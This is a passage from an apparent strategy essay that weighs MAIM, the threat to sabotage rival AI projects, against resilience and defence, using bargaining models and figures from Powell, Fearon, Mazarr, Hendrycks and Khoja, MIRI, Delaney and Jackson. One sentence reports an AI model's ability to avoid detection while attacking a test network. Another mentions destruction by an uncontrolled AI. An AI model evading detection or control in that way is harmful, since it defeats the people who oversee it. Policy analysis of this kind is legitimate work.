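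Powell's general condition for war is that the shift in power exceeds the bargaining surplus, the amount the two sides save by not fighting. Here the shift is 30, from 40 to 70, and the surplus is 20. If defences limited the leader's later chance to 65 per cent, the shift would be only 15. The rival could expect to keep 45 by waiting, so it would no longer gain from an early war.

Defence can also reduce the danger of a sudden attack. The political scientists Leventoğlu and Slantchev explain that an advantage from striking first works like a rapid shift in power, because a state that holds back lets its rival take the advantage. A power grid that restarts quickly, or missiles that survive an attack, make striking first less useful. These defences do not prevent the slower shift in power that comes from unequal growth.

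A defence that fails all at once would be particularly dangerous. In the duration model, a rival with a ten-cent defence is safe for 5.5 years and then helpless, so it has a strong reason to strike in the fifth year. A mixture of defences that weaken at different times would spread out the loss. Powell adds that states can offset some changes in wealth by shifting money from civilian uses to arms, so a sharp economic shift need not cause an equally sharp military one.

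Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose how much to arm, and finds that arming to deter an attack makes peace less valuable. A rival that must spend 5 per cent of its income on defence can tolerate that burden. If the figure climbs to 40 per cent indefinitely, a risky war that might end the contest becomes more attractive. This danger is smaller with defences that the rival buys once than with those it has to expand every year.

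### Resilience or sabotage

Mazarr bases a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium on defence. It includes resilience and continued investment in AI. The United States and China would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would greatly improve its intelligence on what the other was building. He compares the result to the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to escape retaliation. He thinks MAIM, the threat to sabotage bids for AI dominance, reverses that logic by making a first strike part of the system.

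Mazarr's proposal depends on AI's effects arriving gradually and unevenly. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with no single moment at which one state could impose its will. Progress in biology or strategy may lag far behind software, because these fields are too complex for results to keep pace with added intelligence. A rival would then face many separate dangers and could prepare for them one at a time. He concedes that leaders who merely believed a sudden shift was coming might still attack.

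The evidence from 2026 supports his claim that progress is uneven more strongly than his claim that it is gradual. GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, yet it mastered AISI's Zero Energy network, which its predecessor had failed to do. Progress may look smooth on average and still be sudden for the defender of a particular system.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered several critiques of MAIM, including one by Mazarr and two RAND colleagues. Their reply predates Mazarr's proposal but also applies to it. They argue that fully automated AI research could bring the sudden leap he doubts. They note that most projections have this leap taking months or years, which would be enough time for sabotage but perhaps not for rebuilding a power grid. They also doubt promises of restraint, since Russia would not be much reassured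 if America promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends.

Mazarr argues that MAIM is impractical because neither state could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also warns that constant suspicion could cause a war by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the suspicion comes from the race and would exist without MAIM. They argue that agreed warnings and inspections would make it less dangerous, and that even imperfect sabotage could slow a project while states negotiated. They are right that resilience does not remove the fear of a sudden breakthrough, but a state that can survive one has less reason to start a war over an ambiguous intelligence report.

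MIRI argues that the gains from superintelligence are ill-defined, which is a problem for both strategies. The possible outcomes range from permanent dominance to destruction by an AI that nobody controls. If a leader expects a prize worth 1,000 times what it must spend, cutting its chance of success by nine-tenths still leaves an expected prize worth 100 times the cost. Delaying the leader's project may deter it even less. In exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the two governments often sabotaged each other covertly, and both projects continued more slowly.

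MIRI also sees reason for hope because governments often avoid gambles that look good on average. A high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter them even if the possible gains were larger. Visible defences could strengthen that caution by showing which gains are out of reach, but they cannot show this for gains nobody has thought of.

Delaney estimates the probability of three steps in the argument for MAIM. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three hold. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and they are not fully independent,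 because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

Defence mainly affects the 70 per cent figure for China's expectation of ruin. If secure missiles and a sturdy power grid halved that figure and the others stayed the same, the total would fall to about 13 per cent. Fast copying would have a similar effect, since Delaney thinks China would see no need to strike if it were confident of catching up. Better defences would therefore make MAIM less likely to operate, partly because there would be less need for it.

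A state could pursue some of both strategies, because MAIM requires only that AI projects stay vulnerable, and protecting hospitals, ciphers and missile submarines does not interfere with that. The strategies conflict over data centres. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden AI facilities, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see this as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM build data centres far from other critical infrastructure, so that sabotage kills fewer people. That would also let a state strengthen its civilian grid without making its AI projects much harder to attack.

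### Resilience as part of competing

Brian Jackson of RAND argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that defence spending can be worthwhile even if no attack comes. He expects accidents, misuse and disruption to become a normal part of using AI, so what matters in the long run is how much benefit remains after those harms. A country could reach advanced AI first and still gain less from using it than its rival does.

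He illustrates this with a runner-up that adopts advanced AI later but loses 5 per cent less to accidents, and eventually overtakes the winner. How long that takes depends on how bad the accidents are. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the winner loses 90 of that to accidents. The winner keeps 10 a year and the runner-up, which loses 85.5, keeps 14.5, so a runner-up that starts three years late catches up after about ten years. If the winner loses only 20, the runner-up keeps 81 a year against the winner's 80, and catching up takes more than 240 years.

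Resilience therefore decides the race only if AI does nearly as much harm as good. Jackson's example also keeps benefits and costs constant. If the winner reinvests its early gains and grows faster each year, a slightly more careful rival may never catch up. He notes, though, that besides having lower accident costs, latecomers can learn from the winner's mistakes and don't have to pay off its development debts.

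His argument is more useful for showing how a rival could fund its defence. A utility that can run by hand and restore its controllers from clean copies will recover faster from both a foreign attack and a faulty AI agent. If a defence cost ten cents per dollar of attack and savings from fewer accidents covered half of that, its net cost would be five cents. In the duration model, a rival that reinvested those savings in defence would hold out for one more doubling of the gap.
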